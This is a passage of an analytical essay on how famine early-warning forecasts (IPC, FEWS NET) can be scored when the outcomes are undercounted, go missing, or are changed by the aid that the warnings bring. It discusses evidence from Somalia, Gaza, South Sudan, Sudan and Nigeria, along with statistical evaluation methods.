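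A forecaster could instead write that famine is likely if fewer than 100 trucks of food a week reach the north, and unlikely if more than 300 do. If 50 arrived and no famine followed, the forecast would be wrong, and the forecaster could not claim that aid had prevented the famine. If 350 arrived, the forecast of famine would not apply, and the forecaster would deserve neither blame nor automatic credit for saving lives.

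### Do donors stop listening after a famine fails to appear?

There is little direct evidence that donors ignore famine warnings after an earlier predicted famine doesn't happen. Many people worry that they will, and the worry is reasonable.

The closest evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who interviewed 81 people in the humanitarian field. Interviewees described donors and agencies as reluctant to spend scarce money early on a crisis that might not develop. This shows that donors fear false alarms beforehand, but not that they give less after one. Some agencies have tried to overcome the fear with "no regrets" programmes, in which they accept that some money will go to crises that never fully develop, on the grounds that timely help is worth more than the waste.

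Somalia's record doesn't settle whether donors take famine warnings less seriously after a predicted famine doesn't come. Famine didn't come in 2017, and when forecasters warned of it again in 2022, donors were slow but eventually paid for a very large operation, which is evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect. Famine didn't come in 2022 either, and in 2026 WFP expected to reach fewer than 5 percent of Somalis in emergency hunger. Donors may have stopped heeding the warnings, but they had also cut funding for other hungry countries, so distrust of the forecasts may not explain the shortfall.

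Gaza is an even poorer test. The committee says supplies generally rose after each alert, including alerts issued after the disputed forecast of March 2024. But the main obstacle was access, which Israel controlled, and the Israeli government publicly rejected the IPC's findings while supplies rose. Israel's response is weak evidence of how donors react to a forecast that didn't come true. The disputed forecast clearly gave critics an argument to use against later warnings.

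Donors can also lose interest because warnings keep being right, as Hillbruner suggested about Somalia in 2011. More accurate forecasts could reduce distrust, but they wouldn't prevent this loss of interest.

Chungmann Kim's study of Afghanistan suggests a way to test whether donors respond less after a warning that doesn't come true. Researchers could measure how much aid rises after an alert, as Kim did, and then compare places where the previous warning came true with places where it didn't. They would have to allow for how severe each crisis was and how much money donors had that year. They would also need to ask donors why they think a predicted famine didn't come, because donors who believe aid averted it may be more willing to give again than those who believe the forecasters exaggerated.

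## Can the recorded outcomes be trusted?

Evaluators usually score a hunger forecast against the IPC phase that analysts later gave the area, and those analysts know that the phase affects how much aid the area gets. Governments and agencies use IPC classifications to direct about $6 billion of aid a year. Some members of the IPC's working groups come from agencies that will spend part of that money, and others come from governments that may want the aid but not the embarrassment of a severe classification.

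Surveys often leave analysts a lot of room for judgment. They measure hunger in several ways, such as by asking what a family has eaten or whether it has skipped meals, and the answers can point to different phases for the same place. Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* reports very low correlations between these indicators across thousands of areas. *Inside the black box*, a study of how consistent the classifications are, found some evidence that working groups weight the same indicators differently at different times in the same location. A district's recorded phase could therefore change while its people eat much the same as before.

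### The pile-up below 20 percent

*Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, a University of Illinois paper, reports that the IPC asked outside researchers to evaluate its work in 2021. The researchers interviewed 21 people who produce or use the classifications, and these people commonly complained that the IPC exaggerates. One donor said that working groups have an incentive to inflate the number of people in crisis because a higher number brings in money. Others worried that vested interests could push up the figures for favoured areas. Nobody complained that the IPC was too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

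*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) tested this suspicion on 9,394 assessments made between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people in 33 countries (the border regions of El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras were counted as one country). Phase 3, which starts at 20 percent, is supposed to prompt urgent action. If working groups were inflating their figures to attract aid, an unusual number of areas should have been at or just above 20 percent, but the researchers found the excess at 15 percent.

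The researchers borrowed their method from economists who study taxes. If far more people report incomes just below the point where a higher tax rate starts than just above it, some of them are probably adjusting their income or what they report. Working groups mostly round to the nearest 5 percent, so the researchers counted how many areas fell at 5, 10, 15 percent and so on. Nothing about hunger itself would cause a jump at 20 percent, so with thousands of areas, these counts should rise and fall smoothly.

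The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-degree polynomial, to estimate what the counts would have been without the threshold. They left out the counts at 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent one at a time, so that no count could pull the curve towards itself, and averaged the results. They estimated the distortion as the difference between the real count and the curve.

| Recorded share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Phase of the area | Number of areas compared with the smooth curve |
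|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 | 46% more |
| 20% | 3 | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25% | 3 | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 3 | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15 percent is about as large as the combined shortfall in the other three rows, which suggests that working groups moved areas from above the line to below it. The pattern holds when the researchers use other curves, and it appears in many countries and periods.

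The 46 percent figure means that for every 100 areas the curve predicts at 15 percent, 146 are recorded there. So about a third of the areas recorded at 15 percent look misplaced. The calculation doesn't apply to Phase 2 areas recorded at 5 or 10 percent. The researchers misread the figure in their manuscript when they write that 46 percent of areas classified as Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse.

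### How many people does the count miss?

The pile-up concerns only areas near the threshold. To estimate the whole undercount, the researchers used 1,849 assessments from 15 countries for which they had the working groups' survey indicators. For each area, they calculated the share of people each indicator would put in Phase 3 or worse, took a simple average of those shares, and compared it with the group's published figure.

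Averaging the indicators put 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, 66.2 million more than the 226.9 million the working groups had reported. The groups therefore missed about 23 percent of the people counted this way, which Michelson and colleagues round to one in five. Using the worst indicator in each area instead gives 488.2 million, which they treat as an upper limit.

The one-in-five estimate comes from 1,849 of the 9,394 assessments. The areas they cover look similar to those in the full set, except that they have more conflict. The totals add up several rounds of assessment, so a person who lives in an area assessed twice counts twice. The 66 million people missing from the count therefore include repeats, and they were not all missing at the same time.

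By the researchers' rough calculation, nudging areas below the 20 percent line explains only about 4.3 million of the 66.2 million undercount. Most of the undercount is in areas where a slightly higher figure wouldn't have changed the phase.

In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Michelson raises the problem that correct warnings can later look wrong. This comparison avoids that problem because her team compared each working group's figure with surveys the group already had, so aid that arrived later can't explain the difference.

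The groups may have reported lower figures partly because they expected aid. The researchers could check this only in Afghanistan, where they found a weak link between food aid and lower figures. If analysts reduce their count because rations are on the way, the record of current hunger already contains a small forecast about aid.

### Caution or good judgment?

The researchers think fear of criticism is part of the reason. "When in doubt, they undercount," said Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers. Their main evidence is that the undercount is larger where an area's indicators disagree more. But they couldn't watch the groups deliberate, and the groups might have had a better reason for their lower figures.

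Suppose four indicators put 10, 15, 15 and 60 percent of a district's people in Phase 3 or worse, an average of 25 percent. A working group that thinks the 60 is a mistake and settles on 15 will seem to have undercounted by ten points when compared with the average, even if it is right. Because of cases like this, the IPC trains its analysts not to average the indicators. The analysts in Tete, Mozambique, discounted an alarming diet score in this way.

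Michelson and colleagues partly answer this objection by recalculating the averages with each indicator left out in turn. The undercount remained, so no single bad indicator produces it everywhere, though a different indicator could be misleading in each place. But sound local judgment wouldn't explain why so many areas end up just below 20 percent. That clustering is the strongest evidence that the threshold itself affects what analysts record.

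The claim that the IPC generally exaggerates looks much weaker after this study. It was based mostly on people's impressions of a private process, while the published figures tend to be too low in 14 of the 15 countries with survey data. Some working groups may still have inflated particular figures, which an average can hide. Donors' suspicion that analysts exaggerate may also contribute to the undercounting.

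An undercount can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that 22 percent of a district's people will be in Phase 3 or worse, but the working group records 15 percent. The district is then recorded as Phase 2, and the forecast of Phase 3 counts as too severe. A forecaster who expected the group to be cautious and predicted 15 percent would have scored better. A machine-learning model fitted to such records would reproduce the group's caution.

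Undercounting could explain some of the forecasts that were too high, but probably not the ones that matter most. The researchers found no undercount of people in Phase 4 (Emergency) or worse, where the IPC's guidance is clearer. So the Emergency forecasts that were too high in Somalia need another explanation, such as aid or overcautious forecasters.

### A death rate in Ayod County

Near the famine threshold, a technical choice about one survey can greatly affect the recorded outcome. Ayod County, a swampy farming and herding area of South Sudan, suffered floods, fighting and cholera in 2016 and 2017. By early 2017 people depended almost entirely on wild foods, and they later called it the year of the *thou*, after a tree whose leaves they ate. In May, the IPC put the county in the worst phase of its separate scale for acute malnutrition, but it never classified Ayod as in Famine.

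*Anatomy of a famine* (Day, 2026) describes the three surveys that the analysts had when they met that September. All three used a hunger score based on questions such as whether a family had gone a whole day without food.

| Survey, 2017 | Households scored | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, a humanitarian research group, June | 80 | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| National food security survey, July–August | 57 | 84% | 0% | 0% |
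| Nutrition and mortality survey, August–September | 431 | 82% | 9.6% | 0% |

The surveys need not contradict each other, because agencies greatly increased food deliveries from July and the early harvest began. In more than half of the clusters in the last survey, people had received food aid in the two weeks before the interviews. Day calls this response bias. But a current assessment is supposed to include the effects of aid on hunger, so the survey may have described September fairly without being a good guide to June. The first two surveys also had very small samples, and the second covered only a limited part of the county.

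The death rate was harder to assign to a month. Surveyors ask each household who has died since a certain date, then divide the deaths by the number of people and the number of days, called the recall period. The last survey first gave 2.03 deaths per 10,000 people per day, excluding violent deaths, over a recall period of 107 days. The final report extended the period to 126 days, and the rate fell to 1.89, which took Ayod from just above the famine threshold of two to just below it.

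The arithmetic doesn't support Day's claim that the extra 19 days added no deaths and only diluted the rate. A rate of 2.03 over 107 days means about 217 deaths per 10,000 people. Over 126 days, the same deaths would give a rate of 1.72, not 1.89. A rate of 1.89 needs about 238 deaths per 10,000, so the final report must have added some deaths or changed something else in the calculation. If only the dates changed, the death rate in the added days was about 1.1, roughly half the rate in the original period.

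Neither figure could establish with much confidence which side of the threshold Ayod was on. The 95 percent confidence interval around 1.89 runs from 1.26 to 2.84, a range more than ten times the size of the revision.

A death rate of 2.03 wouldn't have been enough for a Famine classification in September. By then no household in the survey scored in Phase 5, and 13.4 percent of young children were acutely malnourished by arm measurement, below the 15 percent threshold. The revision mattered more for June, when 29 percent of households had scored in Phase 5 and 21.3 percent of the children measured were acutely malnourished, leaving the death rate as the only remaining condition. The recall period of about four months mixed deaths from around June with deaths from a calmer August.

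Day worked as a humanitarian analyst in South Sudan and uses the case to promote another method, which maps how causes such as floods and disease reinforce each other. That method avoids the threshold but also gives an evaluator less to check, because it tracks whether conditions are getting better or worse rather than how many people are dying. A forecast of Famine in Ayod in early 2017 would have been scored as a false alarm, though a slightly different recall period might have changed that.

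### Sudan leaves the IPC

Governments can also put pressure on analysts directly. In August 2024, the IPC Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur state. In a letter dated 23 December, the day before another IPC report came out, Sudan's agriculture minister suspended the government's participation in the IPC, according to Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024). The government accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined the country's "sovereignty and dignity", according to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy.

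The IPC report identified famine in at least five areas of Sudan and projected it in five more by May 2025 (WFP's *Food and nutrition crisis deepens across Sudan* (2024) lists them). Sudan's government rejected the finding, calling the analysis speculative and saying that it lacked field data and that the IPC should have consulted a government team before publishing, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024).

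Field data was scarce, but the government had little standing to blame the analysts. UN experts had accused both sides in Sudan's war of obstructing humanitarian access, which surveyors need as much as aid workers do. The committee found famine only where it had reliable data, so an area missing from its list may have had no famine or may have been inaccessible to surveyors. An evaluator who reads the list as a complete record will count both kinds of area as places without famine.

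Sudan's withdrawal didn't stop this report, because the committee is independent of the national working group. Governments can interfere more easily with the routine classifications, because they take part in them and decide who can travel. They can block data collection by denying surveyors permits, without falsifying any figures. Columbia University's *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* warns that authorities often restrict or manipulate data on deaths in particular. Even without interference, the records can miss a famine. The paper adds that the Dutch famine of 1944–45, when infant mortality in major cities rose to four times its pre-war level, wouldn't have met today's IPC threshold for deaths among young children.

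### When the monitoring stops

A donor can interrupt the record of outcomes, just as a government under scrutiny can. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the United States froze foreign aid. The interruption lasted through June and affected two of the year's three main rounds of analysis, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). As a result, forecasts that FEWS NET had published in October 2024 for the following spring could not be checked against the usual assessment.

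FEWS NET took time to restart. Its *Global Food Security Update*, published in May 2025, did not give phases for areas within countries or new estimates of how many people needed food aid. Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen* reports that Chemonics, the main contractor, had laid off more than 60 percent of its American staff and was still waiting for at least $100 million from the US government.

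In August 2026, FEWS NET stopped reporting on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen. Two months earlier, its *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) had warned about the possible effects of extreme flooding in Somalia. Rajiv Shah, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, said the halt would remove information about 38.1 million people expected to be in crisis or worse that year (*Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation*, 2026). On 31 August the State Department said that reporting on all three countries would resume in September, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). It's unclear whether reporting resumed. FEWS NET had also published nothing on Gaza's hunger crisis since autumn 2025.

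Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official who now leads Refugees International, told NPR that the administration didn't want its own system to document the damage from its aid cuts. The State Department said that coverage has always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities". Konyndyk offered no direct evidence of the motive. But the United States had a conflict of interest whatever the reason for the halt, because it had cut aid to all three countries and also paid for the forecasts that would show what happened next.

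The IPC kept working in Somalia, where it published an analysis in September and an update in November for displaced people around Baidoa (IPC, *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition*, 2026). In Yemen, the IPC was a poorer substitute. Its 2026 analysis there found about 5 million people in Phase 3 or worse, but covered only government-controlled areas (WFP, *Nearly half of the population in Government-controlled areas of Yemen*, 2026). Before the halt, FEWS NET (2026) expected Yemen to account for more than a tenth of the 115 to 125 million people who would need food aid across the countries it monitored, or at least 11.5 million. The two organizations count differently, but the IPC's analysis evidently missed much of Yemen's hunger.

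The gaps extend well beyond these countries. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026), which UN agencies and their partners compile each year, estimated that 266 million people were in Phase 3 or worse during 2025. That was fewer than the year before, mainly because the report covered fewer countries. In the countries it did cover, the share of people in Phase 3 or worse rose from 22.7 to 22.9 percent. Of the 65 countries and territories selected for analysis, 18 had no usable data. They included Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and the Republic of Congo, which together had more than 27 million acutely hungry people in 2024, according to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026).

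The World Bank estimates that 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis in 2025, or 13 percent, lived in countries without usable data, although the same article gives the share as "nearly one in three". Other figures in the article suggest the gaps will grow. WFP's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025, and in March 2026 only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could collect new survey data for their regional hunger analysis.

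Shah hopes that satellites, AI and mobile phones can strengthen early warning. *When crises disappear from view* (2026), from the food policy research institute IFPRI, agrees that they can fill some gaps but argues that agencies still need regular household surveys. Agencies do need surveys to check forecasts. A satellite can show that a crop failed in a district no surveyor can enter, and a model can estimate how many people are hungry there. But if the forecaster used the same satellite data, the forecast and the "outcome" may agree because both contain the same error.

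### Why it matters which places go missing

Districts drop out of the record because of war, obstruction or lack of money. War and obstruction also make hunger worse and harder to predict, so losing these districts could bias the score, whereas random gaps would mainly leave evaluators with less data.

A forecaster's score can rise when outcomes go unrecorded, even if the forecasts are no better. Suppose a forecaster covers 80 peaceful districts and 20 at war, and is right about 72 of the peaceful ones and 10 of those at war. The overall score is 82 percent. Then fighting stops the surveys in 16 of the districts at war, and the forecaster is right about two of the remaining four. The score rises to 88 percent, because 74 of the 84 forecasts that can still be checked are correct.

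Dropping a district can also lower the score, because one that has been besieged and in Phase 4 for three years may be easy to predict. But FEWS NET's accuracy has been lowest in Somalia and South Sudan, so losing data from places like these would probably make forecasters look better than they are. Missing data can also weaken a model. If it is trained on many droughts in peaceful districts and few sieges, it will have little basis for predicting how a siege affects people's food, and a test on the districts that still have data won't reveal the weakness.

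Missing data also make it harder to tell averted crises from false alarms. Fighting that keeps surveyors out often keeps aid out too, so data are missing from many of the districts where evaluators could have compared a forecast with something close to the outcome without aid.

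## How can a forecast that aid has overturned be scored?

Hope Michelson, who led the study showing that the IPC undercounts hunger, told UC Santa Barbara that when hunger assessments bring aid that prevents the crisis, "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". She qualified this with "in a sense", and it doesn't hold in every case. A projection that allows for the aid that later arrives can be both useful and right, and aid can save many lives without moving a district out of its phase. But when a warning brings in aid that the projection didn't allow for, the recorded phase no longer shows whether the warning was sound.

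To score a warning that aid has overturned, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the aid. The weakest methods require little more than better record-keeping, while the strongest requires agencies to decide by lottery who gets food first.

### Writing the aid into the forecast

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by stating how much aid the forecast assumes, as in the earlier example of food trucks entering northern Gaza. FEWS NET already describes its scenarios as "if-then" statements at their core.

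An IPC projection counts regular yearly programmes and planned aid that will probably arrive, but not new requests for aid. It therefore describes what would happen if nobody responded to it with new money. This is useful for showing donors what to expect if they give nothing more, but comparing the projection with what happened is a poor test of its accuracy once donors have responded.

FEWS NET maps mark aid with two symbols, a bag and an exclamation mark. The bag shows how much food aid an area gets. A white bag means at least a quarter of households get between 25 and 50 percent of their calories from aid, and a grey bag means at least a quarter get half or more. The exclamation mark is FEWS NET's judgment that the area would probably be at least one phase worse without the aid. An agency can check the amount of food against its delivery records, but nobody can observe the phase the area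 would have been in without it.

In June 2026, for example, FEWS NET (2026) projected Crisis with an exclamation mark for Karo-Peli, a province of Burkina Faso, until September. This meant Phase 3 with the planned food aid and probably Phase 4 or worse without it. If the food failed to arrive and the province reached Phase 4, an evaluator who looked only at the map's colour would call the forecast wrong, although it had covered that case.

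The exclamation mark also doesn't show whether aid made a difference of one phase or two. FEWS NET's *Famine may be ongoing in inaccessible areas of the northeast* (2016) gave it to five places in the Nigerian state of Borno where people had gathered after fleeing the war with the Islamist group Boko Haram. These places were in Phase 3 only because of food aid, and FEWS NET thought they could have been in Famine (Phase 5) without it.

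FEWS NET also defines its national totals of people in need to include those in Phases 1 and 2 who would probably be in Phase 3 or worse without food aid. FEWS NET (2026) gives each total as a range because data are often poor and analysts rely partly on judgment. The IPC partnership has no procedure in its manual for estimating need without aid, but it considers such an analysis important and has committed to exploring one.

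A fuller conditional forecast would give a separate chance for each level of aid. For one kind of district, it might look like this:

| Households that aid reaches | Forecast chance of Emergency |
|---|---|
| Under 25% | 70% |
| 25–50% | 40% |
| Over 50% | 15% |

The evaluator later looks up how much aid arrived and scores only the row for that amount. If aid reached between a quarter and half of households in 50 such districts, about 20 of them should have reached Emergency.

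The top row is the weak point because nobody can score it where plenty of aid always arrives. A forecaster could write 95 percent there instead of 70 without being caught, and one who wants donors to pay has a reason to do so. The lower rows can mislead too. If agencies send the most food to districts that are turning out worse than expected, those districts will do worse than their row predicts, and the forecaster will be blamed for a mismatch caused by the agencies' sensible targeting.

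### Scoring the rain instead of the hunger

Food aid doesn't affect rainfall, so an evaluator can score a rainfall forecast without knowing what aid followed, as long as the forecaster recorded the rainfall forecast separately. FEWS NET asks its analysts to do this, and its *Building Rainfall Assumptions for Scenario Development* (2018) is guidance on that one step.

FEWS NET's 2016 report on Nigeria made several assumptions that anyone could have scored by the middle of 2017, whatever had happened to hunger in Borno. FEWS NET assumed that the 2017 rains would start on time, in February or March in the south, and that most areas would get average rainfall. It also expected the naira to keep losing value and grain prices to fall or hold steady until February, then start rising in March.

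Another advantage of weather forecasts is that researchers can test them on the past. *Examining the value of global seasonal reference evapotranspiration forecasts* (2017) recreated seasonal forecasts for 1982 to 2009 and evaluated their skill. Evapotranspiration is the water that soil and plants lose to the air, and it helps show whether crops are drying out. This method gives researchers 28 years of tests without waiting for another drought.

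The method assumes that a forecaster who is right about the causes of hunger will also be right about hunger, which is often untrue. Malawi's drought insurance didn't pay in 2016 because its model was based on the wrong kind of maize, and scoring rainfall forecasts would not have revealed the mistake. Aid can also change some of the causes. Free grain can lower local food prices and cash payments can raise them, so an evaluator should treat those prices as partly an outcome of aid. Rainfall and world wheat prices are safer to use because aid is less likely to affect them.

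Scoring the causes is still worth doing because it is cheap and can expose forecasts that were right only by luck.

### Places that aid didn't reach

Flagged places that get no aid show a real outcome without aid but, like ignored warnings, they are a biased sample.

In Borno, food reached the five places in Phase 3 but not large areas in the north and centre of the state, where FEWS NET saw a continuing risk of Famine. The fighting that kept agencies out also disrupted farming and trade, so the unreached areas would probably have been hungrier even if no one had received aid. Attributing the whole difference to the food would therefore overstate its effect. Such comparisons can also understate the effect of aid. If agencies skip districts that seem likely to cope, the unreached districts will do well without it.

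The outcome data are worse in such places too. FEWS NET judged conditions in the inaccessible parts of Borno from neighbouring areas and the physical state of people who had come out. Those who get out may be the strongest, who could manage the walk, or the most desperate.

An evaluator would do better to study a place that aid did not reach for a reason unrelated to hunger. Madagali, in the neighbouring state of Adamawa, comes fairly close. International agencies stayed out because of a security rule as well as the danger itself. The UN still classed Madagali as inaccessible, although FEWS NET reported that the road from Michika, the next district, was safe.

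Even so, the two districts differed, because conflict had emptied almost all of Madagali's towns but fewer of Michika's. The survey that might have helped compare them had to replace two sampling areas there because surveyors couldn't get in. It found that 5.3 percent of children across northern Adamawa were acutely malnourished, which fits Phase 2, while FEWS NET put Madagali in Phase 4.

Researchers can improve such comparisons by matching places on rainfall, prices and violence, or by comparing how each place changed over time, as Chungmann Kim did in Afghanistan. Both methods are hard to rely on in a war, because matching removes only measured differences, and comparing changes assumes that the places would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

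### Either side of a trigger

A trigger unintentionally creates a better comparison, between districts just above it and districts just below it. Suppose a scheme pays out when a drought index reaches 60. A district at 60.5 gets money and a district at 59.5 doesn't, though their droughts are almost identical. If 20 percent of the districts just above the line reach Emergency and 55 percent of those just below it do, the money is the most likely explanation. The 55 percent is a fair estimate of how many of the paid districts near the line would have reached Emergency without the money. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

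The comparison works only if nobody can push a district across the line and nothing else changes there. IPC classifications are a poor fit for the first condition because areas cluster just below the line for Phase 3. Areas on either side may differ in how a committee treated them as well as in how hungry they are. Michelson's team found no undercount at Phase 4, so a trigger set there may be safer. According to Seyffer and colleagues, the Red Cross uses one in Zimbabwe, where a FEWS NET projection of Phase 4 releases the second stage of its drought plan. A satellite rainfall reading is even harder to influence.

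Other donors can help districts that just missed a payment, which makes the payment look less effective than it was. There may also be too few cases. A scheme with one trigger for a whole country yields one observation per season, so it could take decades to collect enough near misses. The result also applies only near the payment threshold. It is little help in judging a district at 90 on the index, where the drought is far worse and people most want to know what the aid did.

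Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that evaluators need some break of this kind when a model always gives the same forecast for the same facts. Suppose the forecast rises by one point for every point by which rainfall falls short of normal, and records show that hunger rises by half a point for each point of shortfall. The drought may add half a point while the forecast has no effect, or the drought may add a full point while the forecast, by bringing aid, takes half a point away. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and evaluators couldn't tell them apart even with ten times as many records.

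They found three situations in which records of facts, forecasts and outcomes can separate the two effects:

- **The forecasts include some random variation.** Districts with the same rainfall then get different forecasts, and any average difference in their outcomes comes from the forecasts.
- **The model is more complicated than the process it predicts.** If hunger rises in a straight line as rainfall falls, but the forecasts follow a curve, a matching curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts.
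- **The forecasts come in steps.** Rainfall changes smoothly from one district to the next, but a forecast can jump from Phase 3 to Phase 4, so a jump in outcomes at the same point is the forecast's doing.

The last of these is a more general form of the trigger comparison. To apply its result away from the trigger threshold, researchers have to assume that the effect of the forecast adds to the effect of the actual conditions. For hunger, it's doubtful that a warning helps people as much in a mild drought as in a severe one, as this assumption implies.

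The team tested the theory on census records, using simulated effects of predictions on outcomes such as income. They trained one model on personal facts alone and another on those facts plus the earlier prediction, then tested both on data that a different prediction rule had influenced. When the original predictions followed a fixed linear rule, the model that used them did worse than the one that ignored them. When the researchers added even a little noise to the predictions, made the rule more complex or rounded its results, the model that used the predictions did about as well as one trained directly on the new data. The test shows that the method can work, but the researchers had written the effect into the data themselves, in the simple form the method assumes, so it may not work on famine forecasts.

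For hunger forecasts, the most promising route is the one that relies on forecasts moving in steps, because phases are whole numbers. The argument from complexity is the least promising, since nobody knows that the true link between drought and hunger is simpler than the forecasting model. Two analysts might put the same district in different phases, but that variation isn't random if one of them has heard something from a local trader that the other hasn't. All three routes require someone to store each forecast alongside the outcome, which costs almost nothing.

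### What would donors have sent anyway?

An evaluator may care more about what the forecasting system added than about what the aid achieved. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, call this the deployment effect, which is the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it. In the earlier example of 100 districts, 20 reached Emergency with the warning and 30 would have with only the usual aid, so the deployment effect was a fall of 10 percentage points.

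They proved that outcomes recorded while a system is running can't reveal this effect by themselves. Their solution is to also record what people do in response to the forecast. For example, a doctor could look at a patient's file, write down the treatment she would choose, and only then see the computer's prediction. Researchers would learn what she would have done without the system, and the patient would still benefit from it.

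A donor could do the same. Officials would read each district's file with the forecast removed, write down how much aid they would send, and then open the forecast. Researchers would use past records to estimate how often districts in that condition reach Emergency with that much aid. They would average those estimates to get the share of districts expected to reach Emergency without the forecasting system, and compare it with the share that did.

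This could recover the 30 emergencies that would have happened without the warning. It couldn't recover the 60 that would have happened without any aid, because all 100 districts received some, leaving no similar district without aid for comparison. The method also assumes that the forecast affects hunger only through the recorded action. Traders and families can respond to a published warning too, so a record of aid alone would miss part of the warning's effect. And an official who has already read about the drought in the news can't really act as though there had been no forecast.

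In Boeken and colleagues' simulated example, about half of all cases ended badly without the system and about 3 percent with it. Their method correctly estimated the effect at −0.47. But as they describe the example, nobody takes the protective action before the system arrives, so the earlier data can't show what the action does. This violates the method's requirement, so the estimate must have relied on some further assumption. A forecaster launching a new kind of aid would also lack earlier data on its effects.

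### Drawing lots for who goes first

Choosing at random which districts get aid first gives the cleanest estimate of the outcome without aid. Suppose forecasters warn that 150 districts will reach Emergency unless they get help, but agencies have only enough food and transport to supply 100 before the hungry season. The agencies draw lots to choose the 100, and they can use outcomes in the 50 districts that wait to estimate what would have happened in the other 100 without aid.

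| | Districts | Reach Emergency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied at once | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Still waiting | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The two groups differ only by the draw, so the waiting districts show roughly what would have happened in the supplied districts without aid. About 60 of the 100 supplied districts would have reached Emergency. The aid therefore averted about 40 emergencies, and about 40 of the 100 warnings were false alarms. From the supplied districts alone, the evaluator could say only that between 20 and 100 of the warnings were right.

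The only extra data needed are the original forecasts for all 150 districts, the result of the draw, and a measurement in each waiting district before its food arrives. Ideally, the people who assign the phases wouldn't know which districts had won. With fifty districts, the estimate of 60 is not very precise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72. The lottery also can't show which of the 80 quiet districts were the averted crises. If families walk from waiting districts to supplied ones to find food, the comparison will be misleading because each group's outcome will depend on the other's aid.

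In the table, 30 of the 50 waiting districts reached Emergency. About 10 would have done so if they had received food. There was food for only 100 districts, so any way of choosing them would have left 50 out. A lottery can be defended because it changes which districts wait without changing how many. It also stops officials from steering food to their own regions, and what agencies learn from it could save lives in later droughts.

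The objection to a lottery is that districts are seldom equally badly off. If forecasters can tell which 100 are in the most danger, a lottery leaves some of those waiting while milder cases are fed, and more people may die than under a simple ranking. Agencies could avoid much of this harm by supplying all the worst districts and drawing lots only among those with nearly identical forecasts. They would then learn nothing new about the most severe warnings, but that is a loss they should accept.

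Surveyors who find a third of the children in a waiting district acutely malnourished have to call for help. The agencies could agree in advance to send food to any waiting district where malnutrition passes a set level, and to count that district as having reached crisis. They would also have to be honest about the shortage, so that donors who could pay for 150 districts but choose to pay for 100 can't give the research as their reason.

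Randomising the date of delivery is easier to defend than withholding food from some districts, because every district eventually gets it. It shows only what would have happened without *early* aid, but that is close to what we need to know to score an early warning system. Trials of early payments, covered later, test whether the money helps people, and the same design could test the forecast that triggered the payments.

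Boeken and colleagues say that experiments with high-stakes systems are often neither desirable nor ethical. That is a fair warning against withholding available help, but it applies less when the help will run out anyway.

### Randomising the warning itself

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose intervention testing, a more direct way to check whether predictions change outcomes (outcome performativity). They would randomly assign one of two predictions to each case and then compare the outcomes of the two groups. The test can detect this effect before anyone builds a forecasting model, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster's real predictions are any good.

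They also worked out how many cases such a test needs. If the chance of the outcome is a with one prediction and b with the other, the number in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the value that the usual chi-squared test must reach for significance at the 5 percent level. If a warning cut the chance of Emergency from 60 to 20 percent, 12 districts in each group would do. If it cut the chance from 30 to 20 percent, as in the earlier example where some aid would have come anyway, the test would need about 144 in each.

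Even that is optimistic, because with that many districts the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about twice as many districts, or nearly 600 in all. Gower-Winter and Krempl call cases where the effect is too small to detect with the available number of tests "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, 10,000 cases per group weren't enough when the two predictions had almost the same effect. They also added artificial effects to six ordinary datasets, on subjects from breast cancer to loans, and found that unbalanced outcomes could make detection much harder.

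Their one test on real behaviour used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that it showed up in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000. A position on a web page isn't really a prediction, so this is better evidence about sample sizes than about forecasting.

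In a famine, assigning warnings by coin toss would mean telling donors that a safe district faced Emergency and not warning them about a district that did. Donors who found out would have good reason to ignore the next warning. An honest experiment would keep the forecasts unchanged and randomise only the publicity, for example by choosing at random which of several equally worrying districts gets a special alert first.

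That test would still be limited because Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that a prediction has much the same effect everywhere, that outcomes arrive promptly and that the records are reliable. If alerts bring food to some districts and set off hoarding in others, the two effects could cancel out and the test would detect neither. Hunger outcomes also take months to appear, and a committee's judgment can be off by a phase.

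They suggest that it may be wrong to use a machine-learning model at all where the effects are subtle, testing for them is too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect them. This advice suits a lender better than a famine forecaster, because people can also die when nobody publishes a warning.

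## What does a model learn from outcomes that aid has changed?

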